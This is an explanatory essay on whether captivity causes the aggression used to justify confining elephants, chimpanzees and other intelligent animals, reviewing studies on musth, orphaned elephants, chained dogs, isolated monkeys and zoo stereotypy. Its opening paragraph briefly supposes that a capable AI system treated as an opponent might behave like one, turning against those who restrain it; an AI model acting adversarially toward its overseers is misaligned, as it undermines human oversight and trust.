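# Whether captivity causes the aggression used to justify confining intelligent animals

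## The claim and what would test it

People keep elephants, chimpanzees and orcas in zoos, marine parks, circuses, temples and work camps. All three learn quickly, form lasting social ties and are strong enough to kill a person. *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity*, a research review, estimates that about 17,000 elephants live in captivity, including some 14,000 Asian elephants in temples, logging camps and tourist sites across Asia, and about 1,600 elephants in zoos. Keepers restrain such animals with barriers, chains or strict training partly because a loose one might attack somebody. Critics of captivity answer that the restraint itself makes the animals attack. Some writers on artificial intelligence similarly worry that treating a capable AI system as an opponent could make it behave like one.

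Critics claim that keepers confine an animal because it may attack, that confinement makes it more aggressive, and that keepers then cite this aggression as grounds for keeping it confined or confining it more tightly.

Parts of the idea appear in *Sexual Mania in Elephants*, a short anonymous medical note from January 1883, which treats sexual excitement in free elephants as normal. According to the note, a menagerie bull with no outlet for it develops a chronic nervous disturbance with bouts of mania, so his keepers must watch him as "treacherous and apt to be violent". The suggested remedies included a low diet, camphor and three-pound doses of melted butter, but not the company of other elephants.

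Roos, Eggeling and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the adaptive coping mechanisms of rewilded elephants*, describe something close to the loop in South Africa, where 22 facilities hold about 88 African elephants. Some captive elephants stop cooperating with their handlers, possibly because of trauma from capture or training, conflict within the group, or the stress of confinement and daily routine. The team lists four proposed solutions for an elephant that has become unmanageable: kill it, move it to another facility, suppress a bull's testosterone with hormone treatment, or release it, which is the only one that undoes the confinement.

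The team says confinement "possibly" causes aggression, and this is the claim that needs evidence, including evidence of how large the effect is. Nobody doubts that people confine dangerous animals and cite the danger as the reason. If confinement makes an elephant only slightly more dangerous than a free one, nearly all of the original reason for the barrier remains. If confinement causes most of the danger, most of that reason disappears, though opening the gate might still be unsafe because the animal may not recover.

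### Four explanations of an attack

Suppose an elephant kills its keeper. One explanation is that bulls have an evolved disposition to attack in certain states and situations, wherever they live. Another is present conditions, such as isolation, a cramped yard or harsh handling. The attack might also result from lasting damage caused years earlier by capture or a bad start in life. Or it might have happened because the keeper spent a working life within the animal's reach, while few people ever stand that close to a free elephant.

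These explanations predict different patterns of attacks. If disposition causes the attacks, undisturbed free animals should attack too. If present conditions cause them, attacks should become rarer when conditions improve. If past conditions did lasting damage, aggression should depend on an animal's history and persist after a move to a better place. If captive animals attack more only because people are closer to them, captive and free animals should have the same number of attacks per hour that people spend within reach.

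Primatologists have run a test of this kind on wild chimpanzees. Some scholars had argued that chimpanzees kill one another because people disturb them, for instance by feeding them or felling their forest. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, collected 152 known or suspected killings from 18 communities. Using the 99 firmest cases, they tested whether three measures of human impact predicted killing better than subspecies, number of adult males and population density did. The best model contained only the number of adult males and population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the human-impact model. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed the animals. Bossou, the site people had altered most, had no killings.

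This is good evidence that chimpanzees do not need human interference to kill, but we can learn much less from it about captivity, which is a far bigger change than a thinned forest or handouts of food.

The same problem arises in a dispute over dolphins, the family that includes orcas. Jacobs and colleagues had claimed that "hyperaggression" is more common in captive whales and dolphins than in free ones. *Are Dolphins Kept in Impoverished Environments?* rejects the claim, citing many records of free dolphins attacking and killing adults and infants. Those records show that dolphins can be aggressive without being captive, but not whether captivity makes aggression more frequent. The paper acknowledges that no study had directly compared free and captive dolphins.

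The explanations can also combine. Musth is a periodic state of raised male hormones and sexual activity in bull elephants. Both free and captive bulls go through it, and Asian bulls normally do so once or twice a year. Some zoo bulls show signs of it irregularly or almost continuously. *Characterization of Longitudinal Testosterone, Cortisol, and Musth in Male Asian Elephants* suggests this may be because they have no other bulls around to suppress it. If such a bull crushes a keeper, the evolved state of musth, the lack of other bulls and the keeper's position all contributed, and capture in infancy may have too. It is more useful to ask how likely the attack would have been if one of these factors had been different than to ask which was the real cause.

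Pilanesberg, a fenced South African reserve of about 550 square kilometres, shows how hard that can be. Between 1981 and 1993, managers moved 76 orphaned elephants there after culls in Kruger National Park, all of them under ten years old, according to *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants*. Elephants in the reserve later began killing rhinoceroses, and managers brought in six older males to stop them, according to *Risk and Ethical Concerns of Hunting Male Elephant*. The killing may have resulted from lasting damage caused by the orphans losing their families, or from the continuing absence of older bulls. Adding older bulls changes only the second condition, so if the killing didn't decrease, that would suggest lasting damage. A decrease would be harder to interpret, because older bulls might hold damaged young ones in check.

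### Which part of captivity

The claim that captivity causes aggression is hard to test until somebody specifies which part of captivity is supposed to cause it. A captive elephant differs from a free one in its space, company, diet, exercise and training, in how much of its day people control, and in how often it loses companions to transfers. Zoo elephants spend just over half of their daytime hours in activities that staff manage, and as many as 80% of the elephants in North American zoos in 2012 had moved between zoos at least once.

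Different parts of captivity may have different effects. In the surveys that *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity* draws on, separate housing is associated with more stereotypy, meaning a repeated, unvarying movement with no apparent function, such as swaying or pacing. Time with young elephants and time with keepers are both associated with less. If the link with keepers is causal, a zoo that reduced human contact to give elephants more freedom might harm them. A zoo could also change several influences on fighting and wounding among captive chimpanzees without releasing them. Those listed in *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol* include the arrival of new individuals, the make-up and stability of the group, and the level of human activity.

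Space gets much of the public attention but is unusually hard to test. A study of 68 North American zoos did not find that space predicted stereotypy, but the elephant exhibits ranged only from 118 to 15,765 square metres, while free elephants roam over tens to thousands of square kilometres. If every zoo yard is far too small for an elephant, comparing small yards with slightly larger ones won't reveal an effect of space, even if space matters a great deal.

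The same review describes an experiment in which Scott and LaDue watched two elephants in a small simple yard, a small complex yard with raised feeders and varied ground, and a large complex yard. Foraging rose in both complex yards, and stereotypy fell drastically in the large one. They had no large simple yard, so they could not test the effect of size alone.

### Counting attacks

The harm to expect from an animal over a year is a product of three things:

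expected harm = exposure × propensity × severity

Exposure is the time people spend within the animal's reach, propensity is how likely the animal is to attack in an hour of exposure, and severity is the average harm per attack. The loop is a claim about propensity. The number of recorded attacks depends on both propensity and exposure, and the number of recorded deaths also depends on severity. For example, a shove that a person might survive in the open can kill against a stall wall.

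An invented elephant makes the difference plain.

| Where the elephant lives | Hours people spend within reach per year | Attacks per 1,000 such hours | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, near a village | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| In a zoo, with keepers sharing its yard | 2,000 | 1 | 2 |
| In a zoo, with keepers behind a barrier | 50 | 4 | 0.2 |

Moving the elephant from the village to the shared yard multiplies its attacks by twenty, though its propensity to attack has not changed. Comparing only the two counts would wrongly suggest that the zoo had made it vicious. The barrier then cuts attacks by nine tenths, even though the elephant has become four times as aggressive. So a fall in attacks after a zoo puts up barriers does not show that its elephants have calmed down. Confinement could make an animal more aggressive, as critics claim, while making the people around it safer,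 as keepers claim.

The formula only organizes the quantities. Propensity depends on who is near the animal and what they are doing. An hour beside a tourist's car is not equivalent to an hour beside a handler with a hook, so a fair comparison has to match the kind of contact as well as the amount.

Wilson's team had to account for opportunity in their own data. Some had proposed that growing human pressure was making chimpanzee killings more frequent, but the team found no trend over 52 years once they allowed for the number of communities under observation each year. More killings had been recorded because more communities were being watched. Allowing for opportunity can also enlarge a difference. Of the 99 victims, 62 came from a different community than their attackers, although chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. At one site, Kanyawara, chimpanzees met outsiders on 1.9% of the days when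 observers followed them. Each meeting was therefore far more dangerous for a stranger than the raw count suggests.

### Stress, stereotypy, fights and attacks on people

Arguments about captivity often conflate stress, stereotypy, aggression towards animals of the same species, and attacks on people, but evidence of one is not evidence of another.

Researchers commonly gauge stress by measuring cortisol, a hormone that mobilises energy, or its breakdown products in dung. *Do stereotypies help or harm?* (Hildebrand and Zaleśny, 2025) reviewed 70 studies of cortisol and behaviour in zoo and other captive mammals. Cortisol had a positive link with abnormal behaviour in 29 studies, a negative link in 6 and no link in 16; the rest were unclear or measured something else. These tallies are rough. In one of the 29, for example, cortisol rose with head-twirling in primates but not with pacing. Some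 animals may use such repetitive movements, called stereotypies, to calm themselves. In one experiment, horses with a stereotypy had a stronger cortisol response when researchers prevented the movement than when they allowed it.

Stereotypy may also persist from poor welfare earlier in life, as *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare*, a study at Whipsnade Zoo in England, points out. An elephant may sway because of conditions in a yard it left years ago. Cortisol, meanwhile, can stay high in animals that behave normally. Roos and colleagues found higher levels in formerly captive females than in wild ones years after release, although the two groups behaved much alike.

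Fighting among elephants is also a poor guide to the danger they pose to people. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* reports that males seldom attacked other elephants, in the wild or in zoos, even during musth, when bulls can be aggressive towards people. Counting only fights between elephants would make these bulls look peaceful, even though they might be dangerous to people.

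Aggression within a species also takes different forms, which may not rise and fall together. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared 100 kinds of free-living primate and found that those with more mild aggression were not clearly more prone to killing. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 zoo groups and found similar overall rates in the two species, although wild chimpanzees kill one another far more often than wild bonobos do. Rates varied a good deal between groups of the same species, which suggests that a group's circumstances, history or membership matter. These findings don't settle whether a chimpanzee that fights its companions is more likely to attack its keeper.

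### When the danger comes first

Keepers choose which animals to confine tightly, and they tend to choose the ones they fear. So even if tightly confined animals attack more people per hour of contact, confinement may not be the cause.

Dogs are a well-documented case. In *Which Dogs Bite?*, Gershman, Sacks and Wright (1994) matched 178 Denver dogs that had bitten someone outside the household with 178 neighbourhood dogs that had not. Owners chained 32% of the biters in the yard, compared with 16% of the others. After adjustment for breed, sex and other factors, the odds of being chained were 2.8 times as high among the biters (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 8.1, where 1.0 means no association). *Official Findings on Chained Dogs*, a page by the animal-rights group PETA, presents this as chained dogs being nearly three times more likely to attack, and a later heading includes the words "Chaining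 Causes Attacks".

The three researchers were more careful and asked whether owners had chained dogs that were already aggressive. They had left out dogs with an earlier bite on record, partly because owners might have treated those dogs differently after the bite. They also found that 53% of chained dogs had growled or snapped at visitors, compared with 44% of the other dogs, a difference that chance could explain. They concluded that aggression had probably not led to the chaining.

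That check is weak. Any difference points towards reverse causation, and growling at visitors did not significantly predict biting in this sample either, so it may be a poor measure of whatever made owners chain their dogs. Of the 101 bites with a recorded location, 51 happened on a pavement, street, alley or playground, where the dog was probably not on its yard chain. Chaining might still have made those dogs more aggressive over time, but it might equally be a sign of a certain kind of dog or owner.

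Selection also affects studies of release. Roos and colleagues followed 11 elephants that had left tourist work for reasons that included refusing handling, fighting other elephants, growing more aggressive towards handlers, and ethical concerns. An animal given up when its behaviour is at its worst may look calmer a few years later whether or not it lives free. Three of the six bulls also received a testosterone-suppressing vaccine for years while living free, so their good behaviour would not be evidence for the effect of freedom alone.

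Studying a change in treatment that applies to every animal, whatever its temperament, avoids much of this problem. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits zoos in North America, has ended the use of the bullhook, a hooked goad, at its member zoos. The rule covers calm and violent elephants alike, so a comparison of attacks per hour of contact before and after it would not depend on how keepers had judged each animal. The comparison would require records of contact hours and of anything else the zoos changed at the same time.

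## How confinement could make an animal aggressive

If attacks per hour of contact did fall after zoos gave up the bullhook, the elephants might have been in less pain, less afraid of their keepers, or calmer because they could now walk away. A zoo would need to know which explanation was right to decide what to change next. Confinement could make an animal aggressive in at least seven ways, and each would lead to different kinds of attacks.

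| Cause of aggression | Who attacks | Whom | When | If conditions improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved disposition | Animals of a certain age, sex or state, free or captive | Rivals, or threats to food or young | In the same situations everywhere | Little change |
| Frustration | Any animal kept from something it wants | Whoever is nearest | Soon after the goal is blocked | Stops quickly |
| Loss of control | Animals whose actions change nothing | Whoever imposes the routine, or nobody | When keepers force something on them | Eases once their actions have effects |
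| Chronic stress | Animals under repeated strain | Almost anyone | After small provocations, more so as months pass | Eases slowly |
| Pain | Sick or injured animals | Whoever touches or moves them | During contact | Stops when the pain does |
| Broken groups | Newcomers, and young animals without elders | Mostly other animals | After the group changes | Settles as ranks form or elders return |
| Early isolation | Animals that grew up alone | Targets a normal animal would leave alone | From adolescence on, in any surroundings | Persists without special help |
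| Punishment | Animals that people have hurt | People and things that resemble the punisher | When those appear | Fades slowly, if at all |

These are inferences from how each mechanism should work, and the evidence for them is very uneven. The most useful clues are whom the animal attacks and how its behavior changes when conditions improve. An evolved disposition should produce attacks that make sense for a free animal, such as a bull fighting a rival, but it gives no reason to expect attacks on people carrying brooms.

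### Frustration, loss of control and pain

An animal becomes frustrated when it badly wants something, such as food, a mate or a way out, and cannot get it. It stays aroused and may become aggressive toward whatever is closest. An elephant in a yard often can't look elsewhere for what it wants, as a free elephant often can, and the closest target may be a keeper.

Experimenters began studying conflicts of this kind about a century ago. *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* (McKinney, Suomi and Harlow, 1975) describes how Masserman trained cats, and later monkeys, to take food from a box, then on some trials hit them with a blast of air as they approached. The animals startled easily, hid, tried to escape, and became restless or rigid. Some avoided food to the point of starving themselves. Earlier, Ivan Pavlov had taught a dog that a circle meant food and an ellipse meant none.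 When the ellipse was almost a circle, the dog could no longer tell them apart, and although it had been quiet before, it struggled and howled constantly.

The animals in these accounts panic, freeze or struggle, but they don't attack anybody, so the results only weakly support the claim that frustration produces attacks. The results still matter to a keeper, because a panicking elephant is dangerous whether or not it is aggressive.

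An animal that loses control finds that nothing it does makes any difference. Unpredictability seems to be part of the harm. In 1927 Liddell and Bayne doubled a sheep's daily training trials without any signal, and the sheep became very agitated. Zhang (2017), in a review of monkey studies titled *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, reports that repeatedly separating infants from their mothers seemed to affect them more when the separations were unpredictable.

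But losing control may also make an animal give up. McKinney and colleagues include "helplessness" among the abnormal states that experimenters have produced in primates. A helpless elephant would be easy to handle, and its keepers might mistake its passivity for good temper. So losing control wouldn't clearly lead to more attacks, and it might lead to fewer until something provokes the animal.

If pain makes elephants aggressive, an elephant with arthritis or diseased feet should be most dangerous when somebody touches the sore place or makes the animal move. Treating the pain should remove the extra danger, even if the elephant stays in the same yard with the same keepers. This would be a clean test because a vet can treat the pain without changing anything else.

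### Chronic stress and solitary cages

An animal usually recovers from a single fright. If frights keep coming, its stress response may stay high, and it may react violently to provocations it would once have ignored. Captive bull elephants may be an example. According to *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity*, captive bulls appear to have a raised stress response during musth and free bulls do not, although the researchers who made the comparison warned of sampling problems. If the difference is real, captivity adds stress to a state in which bulls are already aggressive.

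Experiments on monkeys can control the stress directly, but they often combine several kinds of it. *Social status predicts physiological and behavioral responses to chronic stress* describes moving monkeys from group cages to single cages less than a metre wide for four weeks. Once a day, at unpredictable times, the experimenters also shrank the cage space further and waved a capture net in front of the cage, for 10 to 15 minutes each. As the title indicates, the monkeys' responses depended on their rank, so the same treatment may leave one animal much worse off than another. All the monkeys went through isolation, cramping and intimidation together, so the effects of the three cannot be separated, which is also a problem in most real captivity.

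Animals also respond to confinement in ways other than aggression. Hennessy, McCowan and colleagues (2014), in *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys*, watched 26 adult males that staff had moved from outdoor groups to single indoor cages. In the first week, 18 sat hunched, and 21 showed at least one of three behaviours that look like depression: hunching, lying down and sleeping in the daytime.

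A monkey caged alone can seem unusually calm from a distance, however, and still react strongly to a person up close. *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys’ affective responding* compared adults caged alone with adults that had some contact with a companion. The solitary monkeys reacted less to frightening objects and were faster to take food from beside the objects. They also reacted less to a human intruder in three of four conditions, but when the person stood close and stared, they reacted more strongly than any of the others.

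Researchers can make a related mistake about the whole species. These threat tests are a standard way to study emotion in monkeys, but for decades the people using them rarely took account of how the monkeys lived. Anyone who tested only monkeys housed alone could have concluded that rhesus monkeys in general react little to strange objects but strongly to a stare, when living alone in a cage caused some of that pattern. Any account of a species' temperament based on captive animals all kept the same way could be wrong for the same reason.

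### Learning from punishment

When a handler hits an animal with a stick, the animal may learn to fear the handler, the stick and anything that resembles them. If it lunges and the handler steps back, it may also learn that lunging makes people back away. Both lessons can be hard to undo, because an animal that avoids or drives off every person with a stick never finds out that some of those people are harmless.

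Two chimpanzees rescued in Burundi show how specific the targets of aggression can be. Poco had lived alone at a service station, in a cage that hung from the ceiling and was too small for him to lie down in, and Safari had lived alone in a small, dark cage behind a hotel. Lopresti-Goodman, Kameka and Dube (2012), in *Stereotypical Behaviors in Chimpanzees Rescued from the African Bushmeat and Pet Trade*, interviewed their caregivers at a Kenyan sanctuary about two decades after the rescues. Poco throws rocks and sticks at people holding anything like a gun, and he once escaped and attacked an armed, uniformed guard. Safari tries to break out to reach people who wear military-looking uniforms or carry objects such as brooms.

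Poco otherwise prefers the company of people to that of chimpanzees, so general bad temper does not explain this well. If chronic stress were the cause, we would also expect a wider range of victims. Safari's general aggression slowly subsided at the sanctuary but his reaction to uniforms remained, which also fits the punishment account.

The case is still suggestive at best. Lopresti-Goodman and colleagues treated the triggers as reminders of trauma, but the chimpanzees' records are very limited, so the link to any particular mistreatment is an inference. They also chose Poco and Safari from the five of the sanctuary's 42 chimpanzees that seemed most abnormal in caregivers' reports.

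Punishment may also affect animals that never receive it. Chamove tested macaques in groups of four and found that most groups had one member that usually touched a very unfamiliar object first. Punishing that monkey, or secretly training it to avoid certain objects, changed how the whole group responded. If elephants learn from one another in a similar way, a keeper who beats one may make others wary too.

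### Harlow's isolated monkeys

The strongest experimental evidence that bad treatment can make an animal aggressive comes from the psychologist Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin. *Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) describes how the researchers took rhesus monkeys from their mothers a few hours after birth and kept each one alone until it was three, six or twelve months old. According to Knowt's *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys Study Notes*, each monkey lived in a steel chamber with the light always on, white noise masking most outside sounds, and no contact with any other animal or person. Harlow's earlier experiments had used partial isolation, in which infants in bare wire cages could see, hear and smell other monkeys but not touch them.

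Monkeys released after six to twelve months of isolation huddled, rocked and clasped themselves, and they hardly played with or groomed others. According to McKinney and colleagues, a grown isolate would readily attack a newborn, which normal monkeys rarely do, or a dominant adult male, which few normal monkeys would risk. Isolated females that experimenters had artificially inseminated typically ignored their infants or treated them brutally. None of this is what we would expect from an evolved disposition to fight rivals or protect young.

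Mitchell, Raymond and colleagues (1966) followed up eight isolates and compared them with eight socially experienced monkeys. They briefly paired each monkey with 12 strangers: four adults, four of its own age and four juveniles. The isolates as a whole were more fearful and more aggressive than the socially experienced monkeys. Isolates that had spent six months alone attacked physically, while those that had spent twelve months alone threatened many attacks but did not carry them out.

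The monkeys isolated longest were more withdrawn, and judged by physical attacks alone, they would have seemed safer than those isolated for half as long. So aggression did not simply rise with the severity of the treatment. Only eight monkeys were isolated in all, so the difference between the two groups could easily be unreliable. But if the difference is real, a captive animal that never attacks may have suffered more than one that does.

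In Zhang's review, monkeys with a bad early life tended to be less aggressive than others in infancy and more aggressive later, so a keeper who raised such an animal might see nothing wrong for years.

The isolated monkeys lacked company, but the normal monkeys in these studies lived in laboratories too, so the result is less useful to critics of captivity than it first appears. McKinney and colleagues concluded that every method of laboratory rearing they considered, except social isolation, could produce a socially normal rhesus monkey. Zhang's later review is less reassuring, because monkeys reared only with others of their own age also showed problems and were usually much more prone to injuring themselves than monkeys reared by their mothers. But both groups were confined, and they differed in whether they had their mothers. These experiments are therefore good evidence about chimpanzees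 that grow up alone as pets, but poor evidence about an elephant that lives with its mother and aunts in a zoo.

The reason isolation has these effects is unclear. Getting the monkeys used to the test room while they were still in isolation made no substantial difference, which is evidence against the idea that they were in shock at leaving an empty chamber for a busy world. They may instead have failed to learn social skills at the age when monkeys normally do, or parts of their nervous system may not have matured without the right experience.

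For years, experimenters tried to undo the damage with unpleasant conditioning and frequent contact with monkeys of the same age, but nothing seemed to work. They finally succeeded by having six-month-old isolates spend two hours a day, five days a week, with normal females three months younger. The females clung to the isolates, the isolates began to cling back, and within weeks they were playing. By one year of age, the isolates explored, moved and played almost indistinguishably from their companions.

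This disproves the idea that the damage is always permanent, but it is weaker evidence about aggression. Mitchell and colleagues saw the abnormal aggression in three-year-olds, so a one-year-old that plays normally is too young to show whether it will become aggressive later.

Recovery also looks less complete when it starts later. Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, put three severely disturbed adult males into contact with a group, and two of them attacked themselves less. Kalcher-Sommersguter, Franz-Schaider and colleagues (2013), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Abnormal Behavior in Adult Ex-laboratory Chimpanzees*, studied 18 chimpanzees that had lived in single cages for about 20 years. Over two years of living in groups, self-injury and the other most severe behaviours declined, but abnormal behaviour overall did not. In the first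 year after the move, chimpanzees that had entered the laboratory at about one year old behaved abnormally in 22% of observations, compared with 9% for those that had entered at three or four. Neither study measured attacks on others, but they suggest that the effects of harmful conditions can persist after those conditions end.

### Broken groups and the Pilanesberg elephants

Keepers often decide which animals live together, and each change can set off a contest for rank. In the wild, the loser can usually leave. Chamove formed new groups of four from young rhesus monkeys that had held the same rank in different groups. Stress and fighting were greatest in the monkeys that fell from high rank to low. If this holds for other species, losing rank predicts stress and fighting better than an animal's general temperament does, and both should fade once the new ranks are settled.

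A group can also lack the members who restrain the others. The best-known case is Pilanesberg, the South African reserve whose first elephants were young orphans of the Kruger culls. Big bulls were extremely difficult to transport, so managers had not brought any, according to Save the Elephants' *Teenage elephants need a father figure*. The young males therefore grew up without older ones.

Elephants at Pilanesberg killed up to 50 white rhinoceroses between 1992 and 1997, an upper estimate that researchers pieced together from old records (Slotow, Balfour and Howison, 2001, *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park*). The killers were males aged 17 to 25, which were coming into musth from the age of 18, about ten years early. Their first musth lasted a full term (Slotow and van Dyk, 2001, *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high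 mortality*), whereas a young male's musth in an ordinary population generally lasts only days or weeks (Hollister-Smith, 2007).

Rob Slotow, a biologist who studied the killings, thought the young bulls had never learned to back down. In a 2000 interview included in Living on Earth's *Delinquent Elephants* (2026), he explained that a male normally gets used to musth gradually, while older bulls beat him in fights. Rhinos and elephants often threaten each other at water holes until one leaves. Slotow believed that at Pilanesberg the rhinos were turning away and the elephants were running them down. Both he and Gus van Dyk, the park's ecologist, blamed the absence of older bulls, but van Dyk described the rhinos differently. He said in the Mail & Guardian that other animals quickly gave way to a rampaging bull, but a rhino would probably stand its ground.

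In early 1998 managers brought in six older bulls from Kruger, aged up to 35. The young bulls' musth periods grew shorter, and as of late 2001 elephants had killed no more rhinos there. This fits the idea that a lack of older bulls caused the killings, but two details complicate it. Managers had also been culling males found near dead rhinos, and each cull stopped the killing until another young bull matured. Slotow also said that the first of the new bulls came into musth only about eight months after arriving, which is when the young bulls' musth started to shorten. If the killings stopped as soon as the older bulls arrived, shorter musth cannot explain the first eight months without killings.

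The mere presence of older bulls may have helped. Free African bulls that are not in musth are less aggressive towards vehicles and other animals when more of the oldest males are around. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports that adult males retreated more often when both musth bulls and young males were present, although their aggression did not change significantly. Or there may simply have been a lull. A few individuals did the killing, so removing one or two of them could have made a large difference.

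Evidence from a second reserve makes coincidence less likely. Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park also began its elephant population with young orphans, in 1983. Its elephants killed 63 rhinos between 1991 and October 2001, including 21 in the last seven months of 1999. Managers introduced ten older bulls in May 2000, and elephants killed two rhinos between September 2000 and October 2001. The drop was large, but the follow-up was short, and some decline was likely anyway after such an exceptional peak. Together, the two parks provide good evidence that older bulls reduce the killing, but weaker evidence of how they do it.

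The elephants may not have recovered even though they had stopped killing rhinos. In *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling*, Shannon, Slotow and colleagues (2013) played recorded calls to female-led family groups at Pilanesberg and at Amboseli, a relatively undisturbed park in Kenya. Amboseli families bunched together defensively more often when the calls simulated older, and therefore more dominant, females, but Pilanesberg families did not, even decades after the culls. The orphans had both lived through the killing of their families and grown up without elders, and the study could not separate the two effects. Its subjects were also family groups, whereas the rhino killers were young males. Still, the result fits the possibility that older bulls restrained animals whose early losses had done lasting harm.

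Losing a family does not always make elephants hostile. In *Identifying the Effects of Social Disruption through Translocation on African Elephants*, Garaï, Boult and Zitzer (2023) compared a herd founded by five cull orphans with a herd founded by two intact families, in a reserve that also had adult bulls. The orphans' herd split up more often and was more watchful, but its members spent more time in friendly contact. Because the study compared only one herd of each kind, any difference might come from the particular elephants rather than from the loss of their families.

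Pilanesberg has an electric fence, so its elephants were not entirely free. But the fence was there before and after the older bulls came, so it cannot explain the change. Nobody had chained these elephants, trained them or shut them in a stall, yet some still became abnormally violent. For this kind of aggression, an elephant's companions seem to matter more than its enclosure. A zoo could therefore produce the same problem by moving young males away from their elders, and a large new yard would not fix it.

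Shannon and colleagues mention five other elephant populations, all founded by survivors of culls, in which females killed people. They suggest that poor judgement of threats may have contributed. Older bulls could shorten a young male's musth, but it is much less clear how they could help a female who misjudges which strangers are dangerous.

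## What surveys of abnormal behaviour show

Most elephants in North American zoos sway, pace or bob their heads. Abnormal behaviour of this kind, which is rare or absent in the wild, is easier to study than attacks because an observer can expect to see some of it in a day, whereas most captive elephants never kill anybody. Surveys of it also cover ordinary zoos, while the isolation experiments on monkeys used far harsher conditions. The surveys can therefore help identify which parts of captivity disturb animals, but they are relevant to aggression only if disturbed animals are also more dangerous.

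### Swaying in zoo elephants

Greco, Meehan and colleagues (2016), in *The Days and Nights of Zoo Elephants*, studied 89 elephants at 39 North American zoos, out of 68 invited. They randomly chose two healthy females over the age of 12 at each zoo, and 15 of the zoos also contributed a male. In the summer and winter of 2012, staff who did not look after the elephants filmed each one for about 12 hours per season, only when keepers were not directing its behaviour. One of the researchers also watched 32 of the elephants at night.

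Every five minutes, an observer noted what the elephant was doing. A movement counted as stereotypy if the elephant repeated it at least three times without a break. The team then calculated the share of each elephant's observations that were stereotypy, leaving out those when it was resting. On this measure, an elephant that rested most of the day but swayed whenever it was active would have a very high rate.

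By day, 76 of the 89 elephants showed some stereotypy. It made up 15.5% of active observations on average, and 68.1% in the most extreme case. At night, the average was 24.8%. Only feeding took up more of the elephants' active time.

To find out why some elephants did this so much more than others, the team tested 42 features of the animals and their lives, and kept the combination that best predicted the rate. A dash in the table means the factor is not in the final model for that period.

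| Factor | One unit | Risk ratio by day | Risk ratio at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers between zoos | One more transfer | 1.175 | 1.115 |
| Time housed alone | One percentage point | 1.009 | – |
| Time with elephants aged seven or under | One percentage point | 0.985 | – |
| Time in activities that staff manage | One percentage point | 0.988 | – |
| Average group size | One more elephant | – | 0.752 |
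| Time with a choice of indoors or outdoors | One percentage point | – | 0.987 |
| Species | Asian instead of African | 4.087 | 8.015 |

A risk ratio here is the expected rate of stereotypy after a one-unit increase in a factor, divided by the expected rate before it, with everything else in the model held constant. If an elephant sways for 20% of its active time at night, the ratio of 1.115 for transfers means that an otherwise identical elephant with one more transfer would be expected to sway for about 22.3% (20 × 1.115). The ratios multiply, so three more transfers would raise the expected rate by about 39% (1.115³ ≈ 1.39).

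The ratio for time with young elephants, 0.985, describes a change of only one percentage point, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.752 for group size. An increase of ten percentage points would lower the expected rate by about 15%. If the pattern held across the whole range, an elephant that was always with young ones would have just over a fifth of the rate of one that never was.

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for night-time group size runs from about 0.57 to 0.99, so each extra companion might cut stereotypy by 43% or hardly at all. That model included only 32 elephants. The team also started with 42 candidate variables, and testing that many is likely to produce a few chance associations. The association with transfers is probably more reliable because it appears in both models, though the two aren't independent, since the night-time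 elephants were a subset of the daytime ones.

The team suggested that transfers may matter because they break bonds with companions and keepers and force an elephant to join a group of strangers. That is plausible, but as with the chained dogs, the abnormal behaviour may have come first. A zoo may be more likely to transfer an elephant, or to house it alone, because it is already disturbed.

The result for contact with staff is even harder to interpret. Elephants that spent more time in managed activities showed less stereotypy, but only in the model that also included species, company and transfers. Keepers had not simply interrupted the swaying, since the filming took place outside managed sessions, and Greco and colleagues thought that good relationships with keepers might reduce stress. But when they analysed managed time alone, elephants with more of it showed slightly more stereotypy,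 a difference that chance could explain. Asian elephants both sway more and spend more of their day in managed activities, which may have hidden a benefit of contact, but the evidence for that benefit depends on the adjustment being right.

The same data don't show that elephants sway more when keepers carry hooks. Before adjustment, elephants whose trainers carried a hook some of the time had no higher rates of stereotypy than those whose trainers never did, while elephants that keepers trained more often with rewards had rates two to three times as high as those trained with rewards least often. The final model included neither factor. These crude comparisons don't show that rewards cause swaying, and carrying a hook is different from hitting an elephant with it. But if stereotypy were a good measure of harsh handling, we would expect at least some sign of the opposite pattern.

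The study also could not test the effects of losing a mother early, which did so much damage to Harlow's monkeys, because only ten of the 89 elephants had records of when they lost or left their mothers. Early life might also explain some of the large difference between the species, because many Asian elephants in American zoos may have spent their youth in circuses or work camps.

### The dispute over enclosure size

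Greco and colleagues were part of a larger project on the welfare of 255 elephants at 68 zoos. *Determining Connections between the Daily Lives of Zoo Elephants and Their Welfare* (Meehan, Mench and colleagues, 2016) summarised the project's results. Space did not predict stereotypy, obesity or reproductive problems in the final models, although the researchers had expected it to be important. More space was associated with slightly shorter walking distances and slightly more foot problems.

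These researchers averaged the areas of the yards and stalls each elephant used, giving more weight to those where it spent more time, rather than simply using the size of each exhibit. The two measures differ considerably because zoos divide their exhibits and shut elephants in at night. According to *Housing and Social Environments*, another paper from the project, the average elephant experienced only about 35% of its zoo's total space, and 199 of 252 elephants had less room at night than by day. A poor measure of space is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

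Space predicted stereotypy when Greco and colleagues considered it alone. Elephants with more space swayed less, both by day and at night, but space added nothing useful once the model included other factors. *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity* reports that African elephants had about twice as much space as Asian elephants on average. African elephants also sway much less, so some of the apparent benefit of space could be a difference between species.

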